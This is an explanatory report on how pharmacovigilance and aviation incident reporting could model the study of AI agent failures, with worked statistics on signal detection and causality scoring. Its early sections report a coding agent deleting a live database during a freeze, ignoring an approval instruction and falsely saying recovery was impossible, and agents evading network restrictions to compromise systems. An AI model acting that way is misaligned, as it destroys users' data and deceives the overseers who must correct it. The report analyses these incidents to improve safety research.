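# Drug-safety and aviation incident pipelines as models for turning AI agent anecdotes into studies

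## What are the two pipelines, and why compare them with AI agent anecdotes?

Drug regulators and aviation authorities both have standing procedures for learning from things that go wrong. A doctor reports that a patient fell ill after taking a medicine, or a pilot reports that two aircraft came too close. Specialists then decide whether the report points to a wider problem, gather evidence and, if the evidence holds up, change how people prescribe the drug or fly the aircraft. In drug safety this work is called pharmacovigilance. Since 2025 several policy bodies and research groups have looked to these procedures as models for handling the failures of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which tools to use and acts on the results. An agent can run commands on a computer, send mail or move money, so its mistakes can do damage even if no person acts on its output.

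### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, posted updates on social media while trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it in ordinary language. According to those posts, which Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to the production system (the one real users depend on). The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

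When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked at empty query results and broken an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. It also said that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the data, would not work. The rollback did work, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced, and the data came back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss a change with the agent without risking live code.

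The customer and the vendor agree that the deletion happened, so there is little doubt about the event itself. Retellings have been less reliable on the details. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents in the news. Its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), gives the outcome as "permanent data loss".

Even an accurate account of the incident doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody outside Replit knows how many times the same agent worked near a production database that month and left it alone. It doesn't establish the cause either. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because the same model had just given a false answer about the rollback, and a language model can produce a plausible story about its reasons whether or not that story matches what drove its actions. Wang, Alam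 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that a deletion like this could come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each needs a different fix. Lemkin complained that the agent ignored orders, but Masad's first remedy addressed its access to production data. If access was the main problem, a more obedient model in the same set-up might still destroy data while running a command that looks harmless. The account also doesn't show whether another vendor's model would have done the same, a question Wang and colleagues have since taken up by rebuilding the incident under controlled conditions.

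### From anecdote to study

The Replit story is an anecdote, meaning an account of one observed event with no comparison group and no count of the times it did not happen. It becomes a case report when someone records it in a fixed form so that others can assess it. A drug case report includes details such as the dose, the dates and the patient's other medicines. A comparable report on Lemkin's database would need the model and version, the instructions, the agent's permissions and a log of the commands it ran.

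Some case reports lead to a signal. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) guidance *Questions & answers on signal management* defines a signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that seems "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". The information may come from a single source. Declaring a signal is therefore a decision to investigate a possible link, and it can be the right decision even if the link turns out to be spurious.

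To check a signal that other evidence has raised, researchers may design a confirmatory study, which has a comparison group. For a drug, they might compare patients who took it with similar patients who did not. For an agent, they might run it many times with the suspected cause and many times without it.

### Why a pile of reports gives no rate

It is tempting to skip the study and simply collect more anecdotes. What stands in the way is exposure, meaning how often people used the drug, the aircraft or the agent. Suppose that 40 users of a coding agent report in one month that it deleted a production database. With invented figures, here are three situations that would all produce those 40 reports:

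| Sessions in the month | Share of deletions that users report | Actual deletions | Deletions per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 80 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 400,000 | all | 40 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 400 | 1 in 250 |

The number of reports is the product of exposure, the event rate, and the share of events that people report. An analyst who knows only that number cannot recover the event rate, and in this example the possible rates differ by a factor of 200. Trends are ambiguous too. If the 40 reports become 80 the next month, the agent may have got worse, its user base may have doubled, or a news story may have prompted more people to write in.

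Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) find in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that every raw count of AI incidents mixes the same three factors. Their example of chatbots and self-harm shows how far a count can diverge from the number of harmful conversations. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 entries described individual people, so nearly all of the rise must come from entries that each represent many conversations, one of which rests on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

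Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that it does not receive a report for every adverse event, that a consumer and a company may both report the same event, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market affect how many reports come in. It also does not require proof that the drug caused the event. The FDA therefore tells readers not to calculate incidence from its database. Similarly, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events, including the Replit deletion, but does not estimate failure rates because it has no count of deployments.

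### The drug-safety pipeline

A drug-safety case usually begins with a report from a doctor, a patient or a manufacturer. Assessors search the reports for signals. When they find one, they read the individual cases, consider other explanations and check existing clinical studies and literature. If doubt remains, the regulator can ask the company for more data or for a post-authorisation safety study, which examines the drug once it is on sale. EMA's *Signal management* lists the possible regulatory responses, from a revised package leaflet to urgent safety restrictions. The American options are similar, and according to the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting System* page, the agency rarely removes a product from the market.

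The American drug-safety reporting system goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in the children of women who took it during pregnancy. The lesson was that somebody has to keep monitoring a medicine after it goes on sale. IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained*, a software vendor's history of the system, says the disaster and the Kefauver-Harris drug law of 1962 prompted its creation. The FDA began a formal reporting programme for marketed drugs around 1961–62, with voluntary reports from health professionals, and by 1969 it had a database, much of it on paper at first.

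### The aviation pipeline

The aviation pipeline draws on both crashes and events in which nobody was hurt. After a crash, an investigating body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board collects wreckage, recordings and testimony and reconstructs what happened. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report smaller events. If a hazard depends on how crews respond to it, researchers can stage it in a flight simulator and watch many crews face the same situation. Investigators address a safety recommendation to a named recipient, such as a manufacturer or the regulator, which may respond with new training, a changed procedure or a new rule.

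*Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) traces the American reporting scheme to one accident. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into Mount Weather on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots reported this near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) to their company, but there was no channel for passing the information on to other airlines. In April 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, started a confidential system to provide one.

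No one can know whether a warning would have saved Flight 514, but people at United had the relevant knowledge, and it stayed inside the company. Lemkin, by contrast, published the anecdote at once. Many other observations of AI agents come from a developer's own testing, and these are closer to the United case. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. Laws in the European Union and California require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but as Mengesha and colleagues observe, these laws do not require anyone to make the reports public.

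### Who has proposed the comparison

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed official proposal in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which followed a request by Governor Gavin Newsom. They recommend adverse event reporting for AI and cite as precedents the US vaccine-reporting system, the National Transportation Safety Board and NASA's aviation scheme. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could do so voluntarily. The main purpose is to help regulators learn about unanticipated harms at modest cost and to give companies a reason to fix problems early. They also warn that reporting schemes in other fields have accepted so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find, so they would begin with a narrow set of harms. In a footnote they add that such a scheme complements randomised trials and large studies rather than replacing them.

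In September 2026 the same comparison appeared in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a thematic brief by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. The brief examines an incident from that summer in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is close to the lesson of Flight 514. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and makes no recommendations. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) therefore overstates the panel's position when it says the panel called for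 the kind of reporting that aviation and medicine practise. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, panel member Qinghua Lu says that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have learned to manage high-risk systems, but cautions that their methods may not be enough for agents that grow more capable and harder to monitor.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misreads the incident, treating a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model and so turning a matter of liability into a technical puzzle. Bouke's audit of 22 incident reports lends them some support, since in 20 of them the environment allowed the agent's out-of-scope action to take effect. But the audit does not clear the models, because in 13 of the 22 the agent carried on where it could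 have stopped. Lemkin's complaint and Masad's remedy reflect the same dispute on a smaller scale. Any pipeline for agent incidents will need a way to judge causes without presuming that either the model or the company is at fault.

### Counting harms and finding questions

Proposals of this kind often mix two uses of incident reports. One is to count harms, so that a regulator can see which are growing and where to step in. Mengesha and colleagues work towards this, as does *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which would label each type of harm by phase, from rare emergence to rapid expansion, so that regulators could direct audits accordingly. Counting needs broad coverage, stable definitions and some estimate of exposure, and a single additional report, such as one of another deleted database, barely changes the result.

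The other use is to find questions worth a controlled study, and a single detailed report can be enough for that. Hooey quotes Charles Billings, who helped found NASA's reporting system, as saying that the usefulness of reports lies in "careful study of the narratives submitted, in all their contextual richness", and not in counting events. The Replit anecdote, for example, raises testable questions. Does an agent destroy production data less often when its development work runs on a separate database? Does a freeze written into the instructions change what the agent does, or does only a technical block on the commands work? Wang and colleagues similarly treat each incident report as a causal claim that an experiment can support or fail to support.

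This report compares AI agents with the two pipelines mainly to find questions to study, partly because this approach gets around the missing exposure figures. A researcher who runs an agent 100 times with a shared database and 100 times with a separate one knows both denominators. The resulting rates describe the test environment, so they cannot be used to estimate how many customers lose data in a year. Counts still help researchers decide which questions justify the expense of a study.

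The two uses also favor different designs for a reporting system. A narrow list of reportable harms keeps counts consistent, but a system that accepted only events with actual damage would have excluded the United crew's report in 1974.

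## How does a drug-safety report become a signal?

Drug regulators accept reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm, even without proof. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines reached EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, in 2025. That year, the EU's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which recommends what to do about signals, assessed 60 of them. Finding signals among the reports takes careful data entry, fairly simple statistics and a lot of reading.

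### From the doctor's surgery to the database

Suppose a 67-year-old woman's eyes turn yellow five weeks after she starts a new blood-pressure drug, and blood tests show acute liver injury. Her doctor suspects the drug and reports the case to the national medicines authority. The doctor could also tell the manufacturer, which in the EU would have 15 days to pass on a serious case and 90 days to pass on a non-serious one.

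The report is valid if it has four elements:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- at least one suspected drug
- at least one suspected reaction

These elements come from ICH E2D, an international guideline on case reports that regulators and drug companies wrote together. An age, a sex or initials are enough to make a patient identifiable, because the aim is to show that the report concerns a real person. "Several people at my gym had liver trouble on this drug" doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody could follow it up or tell whether the same people are already in the database. If an element is missing, the recipient tries to obtain it before submitting the case.

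A valid report can still be thin. The dose, the dates, the test results and the patient's other medicines are not among the four elements, although assessors need them to judge whether the drug was to blame. Even basic details are often absent. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, compared four large databases and found the patient's age in only 60.4% of reports in the main American drug database, and the patient's sex in 53.8%. (They left out reports on COVID-19 vaccines.)

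Next, a coder translates the doctor's words into standard terms. For reactions, most of the world uses MedDRA, a medical dictionary with five levels. The coder enters "feeling queasy" at the lowest level, and the dictionary links it to the preferred term "nausea", then to two broader groups and finally to gastrointestinal disorders. Drug names go through a similar dictionary, which groups a brand name with its active substance.

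Coding affects what analysts can find later. One doctor might describe liver injury as hepatitis, another as jaundice and a third as raised liver enzymes. If coders record these under separate terms, twenty similar cases can look like several small, unrelated groups. MedDRA has ready-made searches that gather related terms, and *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* explains that these come in narrow and broad versions. The broad version misses fewer cases but picks up more that don't belong.

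A single case can also produce duplicate reports. The woman's doctor may write to the authority while the hospital writes to the manufacturer, and if a journal publishes her case, other companies that sell the same substance may submit it too. Pink Sheet's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes companies that created duplicates while trying to help. They downloaded case reports from the database, reworked them and sent them back with no new information about the patient.

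Reports rarely carry a name, so software has to find duplicates by looking for pairs that resemble each other. Panajotovikj and Mestres compared the drug, the reaction, the time between the two, the day of the event, and the patient's age, sex and region, among other fields. They treated two reports as duplicates if everything matched, or if a single entry was missing or differed by one character in one of three fields. This cut the American drug database from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. It cut VigiBase, the global database of the World Health Organization (WHO), from 42.4 million to 39.5 million, about 7%. An earlier VigiBase analysis, *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, used the duplicate flags of the centre that runs the database and removed only about 2%. The data are from different years, but the gap also suggests that the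 number of duplicates found depends a good deal on the matching rule, which can miss copies if it is too strict or discard real patients if it is too loose.

### The main databases

The table gives the size of each database at the end of 2025, before the removal of duplicates.

| Database | Who runs it | Main coverage | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO | Medicines and vaccines, more than 160 countries | 42.4 million |
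| EudraVigilance | EMA | Medicines authorised or on trial in the European Economic Area | 31.3 million |
| FAERS (now part of AEMS) | FDA | Drugs and biological products, United States | 26.3 million |
| VAERS (now also shown in AEMS) | FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Vaccines, United States | 2.7 million |

One case can have several reports. When the woman's doctor sends in new test results, EudraVigilance stores them as a follow-up report on the same case, so its 31.3 million reports describe 17.9 million cases.

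The databases also overlap. VigiBase receives reports from national systems, and Panajotovikj and Mestres found that it contains 54.7% of the reports in FAERS. An analyst who sees a pattern in FAERS and then tries to confirm it in VigiBase may be looking at many of the same patients.

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, at an annual cost of about $37 million. Reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal products moved to AEMS first, and the FDA planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May. The change is less radical than the announcement suggests. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes AEMS as FAERS under a new name, with vaccine records added and reports processed in real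 time. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus) notes that the VAERS website, reporting infrastructure and reporting requirements are unchanged.

The FDA now publishes the reports in near real time rather than every quarter. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that it is unclear how anyone will check their credibility at that speed. The FDA warns users that nobody has verified the reports. Fiscus expects more claims of vaccine injury to follow, partly because the dashboard leaves out most of the narrative that would help readers interpret a case.

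### Finding a pattern with disproportionality

Suppose the database now has 20 reports of acute liver injury with the new blood-pressure drug. Analysts don't know how many people took the drug or what share of cases were reported, so they compare the drug with the rest of the database, a method called disproportionality analysis. They calculate what share of the new drug's reports concern liver injury, and then the same share for all other drugs.

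| | Liver injury | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 198,800 | 199,000 |
| Total | 220 | 199,780 | 200,000 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (200 / 199,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.001005 ≈ 19.9

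Liver injury makes up 2% of the new drug's reports and about 0.1% of the others. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (20 × 198,800) / (980 × 200) ≈ 20.3

The two are close whenever the reaction is a small part of all reports, as it is here.

The information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses for VigiBase, starts from the number of reports one would expect if the drug and the reaction had nothing to do with each other. The new drug accounts for 1,000 of the 200,000 reports, and 220 reports in all concern liver injury, so the expected number is 1,000 × 220 / 200,000 = 1.1. The IC compares this with the 20 that arrived:

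IC = log₂ [(20 + 0.5) / (1.1 + 0.5)] ≈ 3.7

Because the logarithm has base 2, an IC of 1 means roughly twice as many reports as expected, and an IC of 2 means four times as many. The two halves added in the formula keep very small counts from producing a large IC. If the database held one report where 0.01 were expected, the plain ratio would be 100, but the IC would be only about 1.6. When there are many reports, the halves make little difference.

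Analysts also calculate an interval for each of the three measures to estimate how far chance could have moved the result. For the ROR, the 95% interval runs from exp(ln ROR − 1.96s) to exp(ln ROR + 1.96s), where s = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

| Measure | Result | Lower end of 95% interval | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 19.9 | 12.6 | PRR of at least 2, chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
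| ROR | 20.3 | 12.8 | Lower end above 1, usually with at least 3 or 5 reports |
| IC | 3.7 | 2.9 | Lower end above 0 |

Chi-squared is a standard test of whether the two rows of the table differ by more than chance would explain. In this example it is more than 300. Thresholds vary between users. Panajotovikj and Mestres, for instance, flagged a pair if the lower end of the PRR's interval was above 1 and there were at least five reports. The new drug easily meets all these criteria.

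The PRR compares shares of reports, and patients who took a drug without trouble don't appear in the table, so a PRR of 19.9 doesn't mean that people who take the drug are 20 times as likely to suffer liver injury. Suppose the drug also causes mild nausea, and patients send in another 9,000 reports about that. The danger to the liver is the same as before, but the 20 liver cases now make up 0.2% of the drug's reports instead of 2%, and the PRR drops from 19.9 to 2.0.

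The ratio doesn't establish a cause either. Patients with high blood pressure may have other illnesses, or take other medicines, that damage the liver. The ratio also can't show that one drug is safer than another. Fiscus quotes the pop-up notice on the AEMS dashboard, which warns users against such comparisons.

Even so, disproportionality is easy to calculate, which has created its own problem. Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 8,485 drugs and 24,537 reaction terms in their four databases, or more than 200 million possible pairs. Most pairs never occur, but among 100,000 pairs with no real link, a test that looks only at the lower end of a 95% interval would flag roughly 2,500 by chance. An analyst can run the same script on the public American data for one drug after another and turn each run into a paper. Critics object that many of these papers start from no clinical question, never look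 at individual cases and present a reporting ratio as though it were a risk. Mouffak and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2021 article, *High Prevalence of Spin Was Found in Pharmacovigilance Studies Using Disproportionality Analyses*.

In 2024 an international group led by Michele Fusaroli published READUS-PV, a reporting standard for such studies, with 32 recommendations for the main text and 12 for the abstract. They cover matters such as the choice of database, the definition of a case and the comparison group. Following the standard makes a weak analysis easier for readers to spot, but may not make it stronger.

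### How reports distort the picture

Most adverse reactions never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by closer observation. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and half the studies had estimates between 82% and 98%.

If only 6% of events of every kind reached the database, each of the four cells in the worked example would shrink by the same factor. The PRR would stay the same, although its interval would be wider. In practice, under-reporting is uneven. Doctors are more likely to report a reaction if the drug is new or the reaction is striking, and less likely if they have seen it many times.

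Publicity can make reporting even more uneven. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie described an extreme case in *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (2009). New Zealand had received 14 reports about a brand of thyroid tablet in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and the media took up patients' complaints, more than 1,400 arrived in 18 months. The active ingredient had not changed. Some patients may have had real trouble switching, but the reporting rate rose about 2,000-fold, and it is hard to believe that the risk rose as much.

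Something similar could happen to the blood-pressure drug. If a television programme about its effect on the liver prompted patients or doctors to report 40 old cases, the count would rise from 20 to 60 and the PRR from about 20 to 57, even though the drug had not changed.

Masking has the opposite effect and hides a real pattern. The comparison group in the table is all other drugs, so one heavily reported product can change it. Suppose the database receives 50,000 reports on a different medicine, 5,000 of them about liver injury. Liver injury now makes up 2.1% of the reports in the comparison group instead of 0.1%. The PRR of the blood-pressure drug falls to 0.96, which is below any threshold for a signal.

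COVID-19 vaccines brought in reports on this scale. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that these vaccines account for 57.8% of all reports in VAERS and 13.9% in VigiBase, but only 0.3% in FAERS, because under American rules vaccine reports go elsewhere. They removed these reports before calculating any ratios. Analysts can do this once they know which product is distorting the comparison, but it also changes the question, because the drug under study is then compared with a different set of products.

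A database of AI agent incidents could show the same effect. If one popular coding agent supplied most of the reports of deleted data, a less popular agent with the same fault would hardly stand out. The registry of Kumar and colleagues also has only 487 events, and splitting them by agent and type of failure leaves few combinations of the two with enough reports for a stable ratio.

### The European procedure for signals

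European regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to read the cases, because statistics can show a false pattern or miss a real one. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) divides the procedure into detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and recommendation.

Assessors detect signals by screening the reports, using statistics or both, depending on how much data there is. EMA and national authorities generated 14,555 standard screening reports in 2025, covering 2,799 substances at intervals of one, three or six months. Under Module IX, assessors may set aside a drug-event pair that is reported disproportionately often, or pursue one that isn't. EMA also keeps a list of designated medical events, serious conditions that medicines often cause. Assessors give reports of these events special attention regardless of the statistics,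 so a few cases can be enough to start an inquiry.

Next, whoever found the possible signal validates it by checking whether the evidence justifies further work. Module IX groups the points to consider under three headings, starting with previous awareness. If the leaflet for the blood-pressure drug, or for another product with the same substance, already warns of liver injury, there may be nothing new to investigate. The same applies if regulators looked at the question when they authorised the drug or reviewed one of the company's periodic safety reports. A known reaction can still lead to a signal if it turns out to be more frequent or more severe than people thought.

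Under strength of evidence, assessors consider:

- how many cases remain after the removal of duplicates, and how many of those support a link, for instance because the timing fits, no other cause is likely, or the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug
- how the number of cases compares with the number of people exposed
- whether further cases are hiding under related terms
- whether the cases resemble one another, for example in the time before the reaction began
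- the quality of the data and, where one exists, the fit with an agreed case definition
- whether higher doses go with more or worse reactions
- whether there is a plausible biological mechanism
- disproportionality, if it applies

Disproportionality is only one item on this list, and most of the others depend on what the reports contain. Twenty vague reports with a PRR of 19.9 might fail validation, while five detailed ones might pass if each describes a liver injury that began within weeks and cleared up after the patient stopped taking the drug.

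The last heading is clinical relevance. Assessors look at how serious the reaction is, whether patients recover, and whether it involves an interaction with another drug. They also consider whether it affects vulnerable people such as children, pregnant women or the elderly, and whether it arises from overdose, misuse or a medication error.

A validated signal then goes to the PRAC member responsible for the drug, or to the country that leads on the substance. The recipient has 30 days to confirm it, which means deciding whether the full committee should take it up. They can decline if another procedure already covers the issue, if an earlier review dealt with it and little new evidence has emerged since, or if the evidence is too weak.

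#### Deciding what is urgent

Prioritisation has its own list of criteria, because a well-supported signal may be minor and a weak one may concern a deadly reaction. Assessors consider:

- how severe and reversible the reaction is, and whether doctors could prevent it
- how many people take the drug, and how often the reaction seems to occur
- whether vulnerable groups are exposed
- what would happen to patients who stopped treatment, and whether they have alternatives
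- how far regulators would probably have to go, from an extra line in the leaflet to a suspension
- whether other drugs of the same class may have the same problem

Media attention and public concern can also raise a signal's priority, because a rumour about a vaccine can itself cause harm during a mass vaccination campaign. Prioritisation is a formal part of PRAC's work, but under Module IX, every organisation should consider it from the start. Regulators may take protective measures before they finish assessing the evidence.

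The most urgent problems follow a faster route. A company that identifies an emerging safety issue must notify the authorities in writing as soon as possible and within three working days. An emerging safety issue is one that may need prompt regulatory action because it could affect patients or the balance of a drug's benefits and risks, such as an unexpected rise in deaths in a clinical trial. Under Module IX, companies should also keep less urgent matters out of this channel so that it doesn't become overloaded.

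In an ordinary assessment, PRAC appoints one of its members to lead the work and usually asks the company that first developed the drug for a full review of its data. According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the company normally has two months to reply and PRAC takes another 60 days to assess the answer, although the timetable depends on the signal's priority. There may be several rounds, and PRAC adopts a recommendation each time it discusses the signal. The first is often just a request for more data. PRAC may later ask for a new warning or a further study, or decide that routine monitoring is enough.

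#### How many signals get through

In 2025 EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, all for substances in medicines with an EU-wide authorisation. PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from EMA and 27 from national authorities. About 3% of EMA's potential signals therefore reached the committee, though this figure is approximate because some signals spanned two calendar years.

PRAC recommended new product information for 26 of the 60 and considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12. Another 21 were still open at the end of the year, and one led to a formal EU review. At its meeting in late October 2026, the committee began examining a signal concerning human normal immunoglobulin, a medicine made of antibodies from donated blood, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026).

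Drug companies have contributed much less through a pilot that began in February 2018. It required companies with certain substances to search EudraVigilance themselves and notify the authorities of any signal they had validated. By December 2025 they had sent 61 notifications. Regulators considered 13 of these valid and confirmed one. The count leaves out signals that companies handled by other means, such as an application to change the leaflet, so it isn't evidence that they are bad at finding risks.

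The European Commission ended the pilot in 2025 with Implementing Regulation 2025/1466. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area must now monitor EudraVigilance as an additional source but no longer submits separate signal notifications. The three-day route for emerging safety issues remains. Mondaq's *Update to the pharmacovigilance legislative framework* adds that since February 2026 the authorities have also had to consider signals of "suspected" adverse reactions when they monitor the database.

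EMA planned to revise Module IX in the second quarter of 2026 to match the regulation, and it told industry representatives that it would not hold a public consultation. In August 2026, EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* web page still listed the changes as upcoming. The 2017 edition therefore remained the published guideline, even though its chapter on company notifications was already obsolete under the law.

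## How do investigators judge whether a drug caused a single case?

Validating a signal depends partly on how many of its cases support a link, so an assessor has to judge each case separately. This causality assessment is a structured judgement of whether the suspected drug caused the event in that patient. The assessor has only the patient's history to work from, with no comparison group. The case of the 67-year-old woman whose eyes turned yellow five weeks after she started a new blood-pressure drug shows what such a history can contain.

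### The evidence within one case

Investigators first check the timing. The injury must begin after the first dose, and the delay must be plausible for that kind of reaction, as five weeks is for a liver injury. If a blood sample from the week before treatment already showed liver damage, the drug could not have started it.

Dechallenge means withdrawing the suspected drug to see whether the effect stops. If the woman's liver tests return to normal over the next two months, that fits a drug reaction, but many cases of viral hepatitis also clear up without treatment. If they don't improve, the drug could still be the cause, because some drugs do permanent damage.

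Rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the effect returns. It is usually more convincing than dechallenge, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. It is also dangerous, since a second liver injury may be worse than the first, so much of the evidence comes from accidents, as when a patient restarts an old packet of tablets. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 of the 1,484,350 American cases from 2024, or 0.4%. Direct observation of patients doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an Ethiopian hospital study of 52 reactions, *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, the answer on rechallenge was "don't know" in about 80% of cases. (AI agents can face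 the same situation repeatedly at far less risk, as a later section discusses.)

Assessors also check whether the reaction worsens when the dose goes up and eases when it comes down, since that pattern suggests the drug is the cause. They look for other causes, which for the woman would include hepatitis viruses, gallstones, alcohol and other medicines. Finally, they ask whether there is a plausible mechanism, such as a breakdown product of the drug that is toxic to liver cells. A mechanism makes a link more believable, but people can think of one for many false links too.

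### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) developed a system for combining this evidence into a verdict. The assessor picks the category whose description fits the case and does not score points.

| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and a plausible response to withdrawal; disease and other drugs cannot explain the event; the event is a specific, recognisable one; satisfactory rechallenge if necessary |
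| Probable/likely | Reasonable timing and a reasonable response to withdrawal; disease and other drugs are unlikely explanations; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional/unclassified | More data needed, or already under examination |
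| Unassessable/unclassifiable | Too little or contradictory information, with no way to add to it or check it |

The rating depends heavily on how investigators interpret words such as "plausible" and "reasonable", and on how they treat rechallenge. *Natural and iatrogenic ocular manifestations of rheumatoid arthritis* reproduces a definition of "certain" that calls for rechallenge only "if necessary", whereas Ha and colleagues require a positive rechallenge. Without one, the woman's case would likely be rated "probable" if her doctors had excluded other causes, and "possible" if she had also been taking another drug that can damage the liver.

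### The Naranjo scale

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues in Toronto wanted a method that left less to each assessor's interpretation. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981) proposed ten questions with fixed points for each answer, and "don't know" always scores 0. Totals range from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

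Suppose the woman stopped the drug and recovered, then restarted it by mistake three months later and fell ill again. The table shows how her case scores under the instructions on LiverTox, an American government reference site on drug-induced liver injury.

| Question | Yes | No | The woman's case | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, two detailed published cases | +1 |
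| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, five weeks after | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Yes | +2 |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | No, a full set of tests excluded them | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Nobody tried | 0 |
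| 7. Did the drug reach a toxic concentration in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | Nobody measured it | 0 |
| 8. Did the severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | The dose never changed | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, blood tests | +1 |
| **Total** | | | | **9 (definite)** |

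She only just reaches "definite". If hers had been the first known case, she would have lost the point for question 1 and scored 8, even with a positive rechallenge. The scale therefore gives new reactions lower scores, although these are the ones signal detection is meant to find.

The verdict also moves if the report contains less information:

| What the report contains | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
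| All of the above | 9 | Definite |
| Nothing on rechallenge | 7 | Probable |
| Nothing on rechallenge, and an incomplete search for other causes | 5 | Probable |
| The same gaps, and nothing on what happened after she stopped the drug | 4 | Possible |

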